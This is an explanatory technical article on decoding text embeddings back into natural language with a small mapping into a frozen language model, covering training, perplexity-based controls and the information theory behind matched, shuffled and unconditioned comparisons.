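# Decoding text embeddings into natural language, and the controls that show the decoder reads them

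## What a text embedding is, and why fluent decoded text proves little

A text embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a whole text. A neural network called the encoder computes it. The vector usually contains several hundred to a few thousand numbers, and its length is the same whether the text is a headline or a page. Search engines use embeddings to match a query with documents that share its meaning but not its words. Other programs use them to group texts by topic or to find passages that a chatbot can use in its answer.

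Nobody can read an embedding directly. Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* that people struggle to tell which aspects of meaning make two embeddings similar or different, which is a serious drawback in law and medicine. One remedy is to train a decoder that turns the embedding back into words. The output is easy to read, but it is harder to establish whether it reflects the embedding, because the decoder uses a language model to produce the words, and language models produce readable text from almost any input.

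### From text to vector

The encoder first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It assigns each token a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts every vector using the others, so "bank" gets a different vector beside "river" than beside "loan". The final layer still outputs one vector per token, perhaps ten for a short sentence and several hundred for a page.

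Pooling reduces them to one. Some encoders keep only the vector of a special token at the start of the text. The more common method, mean pooling, takes the average of all *n* token vectors:

e = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

Averaging can lose information, since two sets of token vectors may scatter very differently around the same mean. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (Hara, Kurita and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss on 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, with a score that runs from 0 (no loss) to 1. BERT, a general-purpose language model, averaged 0.396, while GTE-base, an encoder made by training BERT further, averaged 0.018. Most of the other encoders also scored lower than the models they were built from, though one scored higher. In the encoders that do well, the token vectors of a text sit close together, so the average represents them fairly. The score covers only the averaging step, not how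 much of the text the token vectors held in the first place.

The further training is usually contrastive: developers collect pairs of texts that belong together and train the encoder to place their embeddings close to each other and far from the rest. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *SemCSE-Multi*, for instance, paired summaries of the same scientific abstract. For a text with embedding e and a partner with embedding e⁺, the quantity to minimise is

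−log [ exp(sim(e, e⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(e, eⱼ⁺)/τ) ]

The sum runs over the partners of all the texts in the training batch, and τ is a constant that sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the value. The value is small when e is much more similar to its own partner than to any other text's. The formula rewards the encoder for preserving a name, a date or the word order only when these help to tell one text from another.

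The function *sim* is normally cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Many systems rescale every embedding to length 1, which makes the division unnecessary. A high cosine means that the encoder places two texts in similar directions, but it does not show why. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible reasons that one score can mix together, among them shared meaning, looser relatedness, relevance to a query and word overlap.

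### Why the coordinates have no evident meaning

Contrastive training gives no reason to expect that a particular number in an embedding, such as the seventeenth, will measure something like how much a text is about sport. An axis might still acquire a meaning by accident. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a training objective depends only on similarities between pairs, rotating every embedding in an optimal solution gives another equally good solution. For example, two texts with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0, and each coordinate is nonzero for only one of them. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The similarity is still 0, but each coordinate is now a blend of the original two. Wang and colleagues ran their experiments on images, but the proof does not depend on the kind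 of data.

Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, deleted coordinates at random from the embeddings of six text encoders and tested the remaining coordinates on 26 retrieval and classification tasks. Deleting half of the coordinates reduced performance by less than 10 percent. They also removed coordinates one at a time. In E5-large, whose embeddings have 1,024 coordinates, no single removal changed the average classification score by as much as 0.001, and 430 of the removals improved it slightly. The information in an embedding is spread over many coordinates, so inspecting them one at a time will not reveal it.

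Researchers can also build embeddings that are readable from the start. In the type that Oda and colleagues study, each coordinate is the answer to a yes/no question. If the questions are whether a text is about health, whether it is about politics and whether it describes research, then "A study shows that exercise is good for health" becomes (1, 0, 1). This approach requires many questions (13,914 at the finest level of their system) and produces a different embedding. Studying what an existing encoder represents requires a method that leaves the encoder unchanged, as decoding does.

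### How a language model scores a text

A language model takes a sequence of tokens and outputs, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats. A program can also score an existing text by looking up the probability the model gave each token based on the tokens before it.

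The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

loss = −(1/n) · [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and the bar means "given". Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. In base-2 logarithms, the three terms are 1, 2 and 3 bits, so the average is 2 bits and the perplexity is 2² = 4. Natural logarithms give a loss of about 1.39 and the same perplexity, since e to the power 1.39 is about 4. Roughly, this is the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model gave every token a probability of 1. If some extra input, such as an embedding, raised the last probability from 1/8 to 1/2, the average would fall to 1.33 bits and the perplexity to about 2.5.

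In this formula, the model scores each token given the true tokens before it, even if it would have predicted different ones itself. This is called teacher forcing. It prevents one early mistake from disrupting later predictions, and it makes the token probabilities multiply to exactly the probability that the model assigns to the whole text. But the true preceding words also give the model information that doesn't come from the embedding. For example, a language model can predict "Representatives" after "the United States House of" without an embedding.

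The same applies to other scores that rely on this convention. *Memory Tokens* (2025) describes a search for a single vector that makes an unchanged language model reproduce a given text. It measures success as the share of tokens the model predicts correctly when given the correct preceding tokens. A model that scores 100 percent can also write out the text unaided, because its top choice is right at every step. Below 100 percent, the score partly reflects help from the preceding tokens.

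### Why a readable output is weak evidence

The task is to recover a text, or at least its content, from its embedding alone. Brinner and Zarrieß train a small network to convert the embedding into a few vectors, which take the place of a language model's first tokens. The language model, whose weights stay fixed, continues from there. It had already learned to write fluently from large amounts of text before it received any embedding.

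Consider two invented outputs of such a decoder:

- "The council postponed its vote on the bridge repairs until March."
- "The museum extended its exhibition of coastal maps until September."

Suppose the first sentence was decoded from the embedding of a news report about a council meeting, and the second from a vector of random numbers. Both are grammatical, specific and plausible, so a reader who had only the outputs couldn't tell which one came from the report. Comparing them with the original text may not settle the question either. A decoder trained on thousands of local news reports may produce councils and postponed votes whatever vector it receives, and some of those sentences will match their originals fairly well by chance.

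Something similar happened in a neighbouring field, where several groups had trained decoders to turn EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity, into the sentences people were reading. Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, retrained one such system on random numbers instead of recordings. When given the true preceding words, the EEG version scored 39.3 on BLEU-1, a measure of word overlap with the correct sentence, and the noise version scored 39.7. Without those words, the scores fell to 13.7 and 14.2. (A second language model, T5, did about one point better on EEG than on noise when it had to generate unaided.) For a sentence giving a lukewarm opinion of a film, the unaided EEG version produced "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946", and the noise version produced an equally fluent sentence about a man with a degree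 in political science. When given the true words, both versions produced the same garbled but recognisable film review, word for word.

An embedding is a far better source than EEG because an encoder computes it from the text itself, so embedding decoders need not fail as the EEG decoders did. But the same failure would be just as hard to notice. *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025) identifies two practices that hid it in EEG research: supplying the true words at test time and omitting a noise baseline. According to *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026), several representative systems still depend on being given the true words to produce anything worth assessing.

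Even a decoder that uses its vector can mix recovered content with invention in a single sentence. *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders*, a blog post on models that compress a text into one vector and expand it again, includes a test on a paragraph that names three models, SONAR, T5 Bottleneck and Text2Vec, and gives their dimensions as 1024 and 1536. One decoder returned a paragraph with the same general shape, but it changed the names to "SONAR2, TomatoBox, and Text4Loaded" and one of the dimensions to "1025 pixels". A reader without the original could tell that "TomatoBox" is wrong, but would not notice a wrong surname if it was an ordinary one.

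In *Interpreting Embedding Spaces by Conceptualization*, Simhi and Markovitch (2022) imagine labelling each coordinate of an embedding with a random English word. The embedding becomes readable, and a classifier that uses it performs exactly as before, but the labels convey nothing about what the encoder represents. Readability therefore doesn't establish faithfulness, which needs its own test. To test decoders, Brinner and Zarrieß compare the perplexity of the true text when the decoder receives the right embedding, the embedding of another text, or no embedding.

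### Where the idea came from

Kerscher and Eger (2020), in *Vec2Sent*, decoded sentence embeddings to study the encoders that produced them. For each of nine encoders, they trained a recurrent network, an older kind of language model, on 1.4 million news sentences to reproduce a sentence from its embedding, then tested it on 10,000 new sentences of at most 15 tokens. Their sample outputs show that the method can both inform and mislead. In one input, a person named Stoller says "i'm not sure". From a plain average of word vectors, the decoder recovered nearly all the words but reversed the order and dropped the "not", which changed the meaning to Stoller being sure. From InferSent, a trained encoder, it recovered the sentence almost perfectly but attributed the quotation to "bernstein" instead of Stoller. Exact recovery was also an imperfect guide to an encoder's usefulness. SBERT ranked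 first of the nine on practical tasks but seventh on the share of sentences recovered exactly.

Separately, researchers asked whether embeddings leak private text. The attacks in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (2020) recovered between 50 and 70 percent of the input words from popular sentence embeddings. Li, Xu and Song (2023), in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, reconstructed whole sentences by feeding the embedding to a generative decoder as if it were the first token. Tragoudaras and Aslanidis (2025) reproduced this result on a range of encoders in *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks*. Another attack, vec2text, improves its reconstruction over repeated rounds. In 2025, Brinner and Zarrieß still described the use of such decoders for interpretation as "largely unexplored". Interpretation requires different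 evidence from an attack. An attacker benefits from a correct name whether it came from the embedding or from a lucky guess by the language model, but someone studying what the encoder preserves has to tell these apart.

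## Building the decoder: a small mapping into a frozen language model

In the decoder that Brinner and Zarrieß built, only the small network between the encoder and the language model learns. This network, the mapping, outputs prefix vectors. They stand in for token embeddings, the vectors that the language model looks up for each token before its first layer. The procedure has eight steps:

1. Choose the encoder to study and a language model to write the text.
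2. Collect a corpus, set some texts aside for validation and testing, and embed all of them.
3. Normalise the embeddings, so that their coordinates have a suitable scale.
4. Pass each embedding through the mapping, which outputs *k* prefix vectors, each as long as a token embedding.
5. Place the prefix vectors before the token embeddings of the text, run the language model and compute the loss on the tokens of the text only.
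6. Adjust the mapping's weights to lower the loss, and repeat with other texts.
7. At regular intervals, measure the loss on the validation texts, and keep the version of the mapping that does best.
8. To decode a new embedding, give the language model its prefix vectors alone and generate.

### Can a vector steer an unmodified language model?

The procedure assumes that a language model will respond sensibly to vectors that match none of its tokens. Subramani, Bowman and Cho tested a version of this assumption in *Can Unconditional Language Models Recover Arbitrary Sentences?* (2019). They trained recurrent language models on 50 million news sentences and froze them. For each of 100 other sentences, they searched for a vector that made the sentence as probable as possible when added to the network's internal state at every step, then generated text from that vector. With 4,096 numbers in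 the vector, the largest network reproduced at least 99 percent of the tokens. Smaller networks did worse, especially on long sentences, and rarely produced a correct word after their first error.

Subramani and Suresh (2020), in *Discovering Useful Sentence Representations from Large Pretrained Language Models*, repeated the search with a frozen GPT-2 and 768-number vectors. The share of tokens recovered depended heavily on where they added the vector. Adding it to the token embeddings alone recovered 44.8 percent of the tokens on average, and adding it at every layer as well recovered 98.8 percent. Adding it just before the output and nowhere else recovered 4.1 percent.

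So suitable vectors exist, but a mapping still has to find them. The search fits each vector to one known sentence, whereas a mapping must use the same weights for every text and receives only the embedding, which may not contain the whole sentence. Subramani and colleagues doubted that a simple encoder would work "out of the box" because their search was so sensitive to the optimisation method and the starting point.

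A single shared mapping did work for images. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) connected several image encoders to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and trained only one linear layer between them on captioned images. They scored the captions with CIDEr-D, which measures overlap with human captions and gives more weight to informative words. On a standard set of photographs, the encoder CLIP with a linear layer scored 54.9. MAGMA, a comparison model in which they also trained the image encoder and extra layers inside the language model, scored 47.5. An image encoder with random weights scored about 5, so the captions depended on what the encoders had learned. These results somewhat overstate how well the method would work on a text embedding, which is only one vector, because CLIP supplied 144 vectors for each image,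 one for each region.

Li and colleagues used a similar arrangement for text embeddings in GEIA, a 2023 attack that treats the embedding as the first token. A linear layer changes the embedding's number of dimensions where necessary, so this is a linear mapping with *k* = 1. However, they did not freeze the language model. In the main experiments, they trained a GPT-2 from random weights because the earlier attacks they compared GEIA with also started from scratch. The network therefore had to learn English, the style of the corpus and how to use the embedding, all from the same sentences.

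On everyday conversations, GEIA's output contained 60 to 72 percent of the original words, depending on the encoder. A GPT-2 fine-tuned on the same conversations, given the first word but no embedding, recovered 13 percent. Its sentences were about as fluent as GEIA's, with a perplexity of 6.3 under a separate language model, compared with 5.0 to 6.3 for GEIA.

### The mapping and its size

The first step is to rescale the embeddings, because their coordinates can be much smaller than the inputs that standard network initialisations are designed for. In an embedding with 768 coordinates and a length of 1, a typical coordinate is about 1/√768, or 0.036. One option is to subtract each coordinate's mean over the training texts and divide by its standard deviation. Another is layer normalisation, which does the same across the coordinates of a single vector. Layer normalisation discards the embedding's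 original length, but this loses little useful information when the encoder was trained with cosine similarity, which ignores length. Test embeddings must go through the same transformation as training embeddings, using any per-coordinate means and standard deviations computed from the training texts.

Let *d* be the length of the text embedding e, and *D* the length of the language model's token embeddings. A linear mapping computes

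[p₁; …; pₖ] = We + b

where W is a matrix with *k*·*D* rows and *d* columns, b is a list of *k*·*D* constants, and the program cuts the long output into *k* prefix vectors. A mapping with one hidden layer computes

h = σ(W₁e + b₁)

[p₁; …; pₖ] = W₂h + b₂

where h has *m* numbers and σ is a nonlinear function applied to each of them, such as the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The linear mapping has *kD*(*d* + 1) parameters, and the one with a hidden layer has *m*(*d* + 1) + *kD*(*m* + 1). For an embedding of 768 numbers, token embeddings of 4,096 and a hidden layer of 768, the counts are:

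| Mapping | *k* = 1 | *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3,149,824 | 15,749,120 |
| One hidden layer | 3,740,416 | 16,339,712 |

Almost all the parameters are in the layer that produces the prefix vectors. Going from one prefix vector to five more than quadruples the total parameter count, while a hidden layer of this width adds only about 590,000.

**Linear or nonlinear.** A linear mapping can rotate, stretch and recombine the coordinates of an embedding, but it cannot treat one coordinate differently depending on the value of another. Merullo and colleagues chose it for this simplicity. If such a limited conversion is enough, the encoder must already arrange its content much as the language model does. Adding a hidden layer lets the mapping extract content that the encoder stores in a more complicated form. It also lets the mapping do more of the conversion itself, for instance by learning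 to trigger a stock sentence for embeddings from a certain region. Training both versions takes little extra compute, so it makes sense to compare their losses on held-out texts. The difference shows how much of the result depends on the hidden layer.

**One prefix vector or several.** With the sizes in the table, a single prefix vector of 4,096 numbers has room for all 768 numbers in the embedding, so more vectors cannot add information. The extra vectors may still help the language model use the information, because the model can draw on different positions when it predicts different words.

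The evidence for this comes from a closely related task. *Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) decodes the internal vector that a language model computes at the last token of a text. Like an embedding, this vector has a fixed length and depends on the whole text, but the model learned to produce it to predict the next token, not to compare texts. For passages of 16 tokens, recovery improved as *k* rose from 1 to 16 and got worse at 32. Widening the hidden layer hardly mattered, even by a factor of 16. The best *k* matched the number of tokens in the passage, so it may well be different for longer texts.

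Their mapping has a further feature, a direct path around the hidden layer:

xᵢ = LN(Wₛh + gᵢx̃ᵢ)

In this formula, h is the vector to decode, x̃ᵢ is the *i*-th piece of the hidden layer's output, gᵢ is a learned number and LN is layer normalisation. If the vector already has the right length, Wₛ leaves it unchanged, so each prefix vector starts as a copy of h and the hidden layer adds the differences between them. With 16 prefix vectors, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a hidden layer half that wide, this mapping has about 143 million weights, which is nine times as many as the largest mapping in the table but still small compared with the language model.

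**Where to insert the vectors.** The input is the simplest place, and Brinner and Zarrieß use it, as do Zhao and colleagues. GPT-2 recovered sentences much better when Subramani and Suresh added their vector at every layer, but that result may not apply to a prefix. They added one vector to the representation of every token, whereas a prefix has its own positions, which the language model can draw on at every layer when it processes later tokens. Supplying separate vectors to each layer would also enlarge the mapping. In a language model with 32 layers, the linear mapping with *k* = 1 would grow from about 3 million parameters to about 100 million.

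### Training, selection and generation

For a text with tokens x₁ to xₙ, the loss is

loss = −(1/n) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | p₁, …, pₖ, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

This is the ordinary language-model loss, except that each token is also conditioned on the prefix vectors. The sum leaves out the prefix positions, which have no correct token. It should also leave out any fixed instruction, such as a request to reconstruct the text, because the instruction soon becomes easy to predict and would pull the average loss below the loss on the text itself. The sum should include the end-of-text marker, as in GEIA, because otherwise the decoder never learns when to stop.

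The decoder trains with teacher forcing, so it predicts each word from the correct preceding words. Training therefore pushes the mapping most strongly to supply information at the start of a text and wherever the next word is hard to guess.

The program calculates how a small change in each prefix vector would alter the loss, and uses the result to update the mapping's weights. Freezing the language model saves memory and some computation, but training still requires running every layer forwards to calculate the loss and backwards to calculate these effects.

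Zhao and colleagues modify the loss with label smoothing. They take 0.075 from the correct token's target probability of 1 and spread it evenly over the vocabulary, which discourages overconfident predictions. Perplexity then has to be computed separately from the unsmoothed loss, because the smoothed loss no longer measures the probability of the true text.

Even a mapping with a few million weights can start to memorise its training texts, so the version to keep should be chosen using texts it has not trained on. Brinner and Zarrieß updated theirs on batches of four examples, checked it every 250 updates on 150 validation samples and kept the version with the lowest reconstruction loss. The final test needs a third set of texts. Related texts should also stay in the same set, because if one summary of an article is in the training set and another is in the test set, the decoder can score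 well by recalling the article.

The simplest way to generate text is to take the most probable token at each step. This always gives the same output for the same embedding, so a change in the output must come from a change in the embedding. Beam search tracks several candidate texts and returns the most probable one. The two methods performed about equally well in Subramani and Suresh's GPT-2 experiments.

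### Two decoders with frozen language models

**SemCSE-Multi.** Brinner and Zarrieß used 37,786 abstracts from invasion biology, which studies species that spread into new ecosystems. A language model, Mistral Small 3.1, wrote up to four one-sentence summaries of each abstract for each of several aspects, such as the species, the ecosystem or the methodology. Each aspect had its own embedding of 150 numbers. The decoder's task was to turn an aspect's embedding into that aspect's summary sentence, not into the full abstract.

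The mapping has one hidden layer of 768 units with a sigmoid activation and produces five prefix vectors. Five other vectors precede these and serve as a general description of the task. They are the same for every text and are trained along with the mapping. With Llama 3 8B as the language model, another learned vector marks where the text begins, and the trained parameters total about 16 million, or 0.2 percent of the language model's size. Llama's weights stayed frozen, as did those of Mistral Small 3.1, the larger model tested as an alternative.

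On 954 test abstracts, the decoder with Llama gave the true summaries a perplexity between 5.0 and 5.9 for six of the seven kinds of summary. With the embedding of a different abstract, the range was 13.9 to 22.5, and with no embedding it was 24.4 to 94.1. The seventh kind, management recommendations, had a perplexity of 13.1 even with the right embedding. Few abstracts contain recommendations, so this kind had only 5,414 training abstracts, compared with more than 35,000 for each of the others, and some of its summaries had little support in the abstract.

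For a study of competition between invasive rats on islands, the decoder described the species as small, omnivorous rodents with high reproductive output, which is close to the original summary. For the research question, it correctly described two competing invasive species but gave one of them "an allelopathic effect", a term for plants suppressing their neighbours with chemicals.

Two features of the design made the task easier than decoding ordinary text. The instructions for the summaries ruled out species names, place names and numbers, the details a decoder is most likely to get wrong. One language model also wrote all the summaries following a fixed pattern, which makes their wording predictable. The task was harder in another way, because the decoder was trained on the average embedding of each abstract's summaries but tested on an embedding that a second encoder had predicted from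 the abstract. Some of the remaining perplexity therefore reflects that encoder's errors.

In **Rep2Text**, Zhao and colleagues trained their mapping on 640,000 Wikipedia passages and tested it on 1,000 others. In the main experiments, they trained only the mapping. They scored the output with ROUGE-1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of original words that reappear in the output with the share of output words that occur in the original. For 16-token passages, scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.64 when Llama 3.1 8B decoded vectors from four models, each taken from the layer that worked best. GPT-4.1-mini, used as a judge, rated topic agreement between 0.86 and 0.92, although a comparison with human ratings suggested that its topic ratings were slightly too high.

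In a test on 32-token passages, one introduced a list of 18 films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards. The decoder recovered the subject and most of the phrasing, but it wrote 14 films instead of 18 and the 80th Academy Awards instead of the 37th.

### Choosing the language model and the corpus

A larger language model does not reliably recover more from an embedding. Zhao and colleagues decoded the same vectors with five frozen models. The Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters both scored 0.52 on ROUGE-1, while the Qwen models with 14, 32 and 72 billion scored 0.48, 0.47 and 0.51. Model family mattered more than size. In SemCSE-Multi, Mistral has three times as many parameters as Llama and generated the target summaries, yet it gave lower perplexity on only four of the seven kinds of summary. The two models divide text into different tokens, so small differences between their perplexities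 mean little. A model of 3 to 8 billion parameters is a reasonable start, and repeating the training with different settings takes less compute than with a larger model.

It also matters whether the model is a plain language model or one trained for chat. With a chat model, Brinner and Zarrieß had to place the vectors inside a user's message and keep the usual formatting around it. A plain model continues directly from the prefix. It can also score text without a prompt, and of their two models, they report a perplexity without an embedding only for Llama.

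The training corpus should resemble the texts whose embeddings the decoder will interpret. GEIA's word-level accuracy was 53 to 63 out of 100 on everyday conversations but only 34 to 37 on Wikipedia sentences, even though Li and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each dataset. The Wikipedia sentences were longer and contained over 30 times as many different names. When the input was a question about the population of Fresno, most of the outputs were questions about the population of a different city.

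A decoder does worse on text unlike its training data, and can produce sentences typical of that data instead. Zhao and colleagues gave their Wikipedia-trained decoder vectors from short clinical notes. For one source model, the ROUGE-1 score fell only from 0.41 to 0.37, but topic agreement fell from 0.86 to 0.64. Vec2text, the attack that refines its output over several rounds, did much worse after training on the same Wikipedia data. Even before any refinement, its ROUGE-1 score fell from 0.38 to 0.14, and when given the vector of a note about a 35-year-old patient with heavy periods, it wrote about a man who "was born in New York City".

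More data helps up to a point. Recovery in Rep2Text rose steadily as the training set grew from 10,000 to 640,000 passages, but the last doubling helped less than the earlier ones. When there are few texts of the target kind, a mixed corpus may be the only option for training. The validation set should still consist of target texts, so that the chosen version of the decoder is the one that works best on such texts.

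### What freezing buys and what it costs

Freezing the language model keeps its own contribution constant. Its predictions without a prefix are the same before and after the mapping is trained, so a researcher can measure them separately and compare them with its predictions with a prefix. By contrast, a language model fine-tuned on summaries from invasion biology will predict such summaries better even without an embedding, so a fair baseline requires a second copy fine-tuned on the same texts without embeddings.

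*The Mouth is Not the Brain* (2026), which connects a frozen GPT-2 to a model of tabular data, makes the stronger claim that freezing the language model ensures that variation in the content of the output originates in the tabular model. This is true in the narrow sense that, if the decoder always picks the most probable token, two different outputs must come from two different prefixes. But the language model still determines how that difference changes the words. Merullo and colleagues describe an effect they call "LM runoff", in which a language model that has correctly written "the beach" may add someone building a sandcastle because the two often occur together, whether or not the picture shows one.

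Freezing the language model also doesn't stop the decoder from learning about the corpus. The constants b in the mapping and the learned task vectors in SemCSE-Multi are the same for every text, and both can push the language model towards the corpus's usual style. For summaries of methodology, Llama's perplexity was 94.1 with no embedding, 16.4 with the embedding of another abstract and 5.4 with the right one, so most of the fall required no information specific to the text.

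Full fine-tuning updates all the language model's weights, 8 billion in the case of Llama 3 8B, and gives the decoder by far the most room to memorise the corpus. Low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, keeps the original weight matrices and adds to each the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, this means training 131,072 weights instead of 16.8 million. Applied to four such matrices in each of 32 layers, LoRA trains 16.8 million weights in total, about as many as the mapping with *k* = 5. The main difference between LoRA and full freezing is that LoRA changes the language model's predictions even when there is no prefix, while a mapping can influence the output only through the prefix.

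Some evidence also suggests that freezing preserves a language model's general ability. *Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs* (2023) reports that a frozen language model connected to images by linear layers did better on tasks for which it had few or no examples. On clinical notes in Rep2Text, the frozen decoder's performance also dropped much less than that of vec2text, whose language model had trained on Wikipedia. But the two decoders also differed in size, so freezing may not explain the difference.

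Freezing the language model lowers recovery. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), which compares trained input vectors with LoRA in a model for images and text, describes the input vectors as "a weaker optimisation lever". The training signal has to pass back through all the frozen layers before it reaches any trainable weights, whereas LoRA has trainable weights in every layer.

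The amount of recovery lost by training less of the language model varies widely. Zhao and colleagues continued training their decoder with LoRA, a stage they call "full fine-tuning" although the original weights stay fixed. ROUGE-1 rose by 0.03, and the measure for pairs of adjacent words rose by 0.05. LoRA may not account for all of these small gains, because this stage used another 960,000 passages. *Generative Embedding Benchmark* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain from replacing LoRA with true full fine-tuning, which raised a score for answering questions about images from 38.0 to 57.0. Mixed schedules fall between these approaches, and *ctELM* (Ondov, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared some of them for embeddings of clinical trials.

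For interpretation, the gain in recovery rarely justifies losing a fixed baseline, so a frozen language model is the better default. But when a detail is missing from its output, either the encoder may have discarded it or the mapping may have failed to pass it on. Merullo and colleagues had this problem with BEIT, an image encoder trained without any text. Captions based on BEIT named the right animal in 13 percent of pictures, against 59 percent for CLIP, though the wrong animals were usually similar ones. To find the cause, they trained simple classifiers directly on the encoders' outputs, without a language model. These also recovered less detailed category information from BEIT than from CLIP, so the mapping was not the only cause.

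## What the perplexity comparison measures

Brinner and Zarrieß reported perplexities with the right embedding, with a wrong one and with none. The gaps between these perplexities measure different things. One gap can be large even if the decoder has learned only the usual style of the corpus, and another can be larger than the amount of information in the embedding.

### Three losses on the same texts

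Take a text x of n tokens from the test set. Let e be its embedding and e′ the embedding of a different test text. The decoder gives the whole text a probability q(x | e), which is the product of its token probabilities under teacher forcing. The language model alone, with no prefix, gives it a probability q₀(x). The three losses are the averages, over the test texts, of

- matched: M = −(1/n) · log q(x | e)
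- shuffled: S = −(1/n) · log q(x | e′)
- unconditioned: U = −(1/n) · log q₀(x)

All three perplexities are measured on the same true texts, and only the vectors in front of the text change, so none can be lower merely because its texts were easier.

A difference between two losses corresponds to a ratio between two perplexities. If U is 0.69 higher than M, the matched perplexity is half the unconditioned one, because exp(0.69) is about 2. Losses computed with natural logarithms are in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Multiplying a difference by n gives the total difference for the whole text.

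None of these losses involves text that the decoder writes. The perplexity of that text is also easy to compute, but it measures only how predictable the text is, without comparing it to the original text. A decoder that wrote "The committee will meet again next week" for every embedding would score very well. In *Language Re-generation* (2026), a study of models that restore scrambled text, the output for fully shuffled input came close to natural English on a statistic computed from the output alone, but it almost never matched the original. Scoring the output with the decoder itself is no better, because a decoder that always picks its most probable token will give its own choices a high probability.

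### The gap between unconditioned and matched

The entropy H(X) is the lowest average loss per text that any model could reach without the embedding. The conditional entropy H(X | E) is the lowest that any model could reach with it. Real models do worse. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, train language models with a separate input that describes the upcoming text, and they prove a formula for the shortfall that also applies here. It equals a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero only if they agree. For texts of n tokens,

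n·M = H(X | E) + D(matched)

n·U = H(X) + D(unconditioned)

and subtracting the first line from the second gives

n·(U − M) = I(X; E) + D(unconditioned) − D(matched)

The term I(X; E) = H(X) − H(X | E) is the mutual information between text and embedding, the standard measure of how much one reveals about the other. The two divergences are errors that make the gap differ from this quantity. If the mapping fails to pass on something the embedding contains, D(matched) grows and the gap understates the mutual information. If the frozen language model predicts the corpus badly, D(unconditioned) grows and the gap overstates it.

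With a frozen language model, the greater risk is that the comparison overstates how much the decoder uses the embedding. The model may never have seen texts in the format of the corpus, so any prefix that puts it into the right style will lower the loss, even if the prefix is the same for every text. Castillo and colleagues prove that a model that ignores its side signal cannot get its loss per text below H(X), the entropy of the texts, so a matched loss below H(X) would show that the decoder uses the embedding. But nobody knows the entropy of a corpus of natural text, and the unconditioned loss is somewhere above it, so a matched loss below the unconditioned loss is not enough to show this.

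A high matched loss is just as ambiguous, because it combines what the encoder discarded with what the decoder failed to read. In *Isotropic Yet Undecodable*, Santoso, Fadil and colleagues (2026) separate these two parts for text representations in general. They conclude that a low loss limits how much information the representation can have discarded, but a high loss does not show that it discarded any. One of their examples is a representation that stores two independent coin flips in reverse order. A readout that predicts each flip only from the matching position does no better than chance, although swapping the positions would recover both flips.

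### The gap between shuffled and matched

The shuffled loss removes the ambiguity about style. If the decoder's predictions do not depend on the embedding, then q(x | e) and q(x | e′) are equal for every text, and S equals M. A constant prefix therefore lowers both losses by the same amount.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret. Suppose the decoder is ideal, so that q(x | e) is the true conditional probability p(x | e). In the shuffled condition, x and e′ are independent draws. The loss on one such pair is

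−log p(x | e′) = −log p(x) + log [p(x) / p(x | e′)]

Averaging the first term over texts gives H(X). The average of the second term is also a Kullback–Leibler divergence, this time from the true pairs of texts and embeddings to random pairs. Palomar and Verdú named it lautum information, which is "mutual" spelled backwards, as Girardi, Oufkir and colleagues (2025), in *Umlaut information*, explain. Writing L(X; E) for it, the ideal decoder has

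n·S = H(X) + L(X; E)

n·M = H(X | E)

n·(S − M) = I(X; E) + L(X; E)

*Information-theoretic Analysis of the Gibbs Algorithm* (2024) calls this sum the symmetrised KL information. The mutual information measures how much the decoder gains from the right vector, and the lautum information measures how much it loses by relying on a wrong one. Because the gap is the sum of both, it overstates the information in the embedding even for a perfect decoder.

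The overstatement can be large. Suppose a "text" is one of two equally likely words, and the vector indicates the correct word 90 percent of the time. An ideal decoder's loss is 0.69 nats without the vector, 0.33 with the matched vector and 1.20 with a shuffled one. The vector provides 0.37 nats of information, but the gap between shuffled and matched is 0.88. If the vector is right 99 percent of the time, the information rises to 0.64 nats and the gap to 2.25. The gap grows without limit as the vector's accuracy approaches 100 percent, even though the information can never exceed 0.69 nats, the full uncertainty about the word.

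The average loss under random pairing can be infinite even when the mutual information is small. Girardi and colleagues discuss a case with two binary variables in which one of the four combinations never occurs and the other three are equally likely. The mutual information is only about a quarter of a bit. But random pairing sometimes produces the impossible combination. An ideal predictor gives that combination probability zero, so its log loss there is infinite, which makes the average infinite too. Text embeddings are an extreme case of this, since the embedding of one text rules out nearly every other text.

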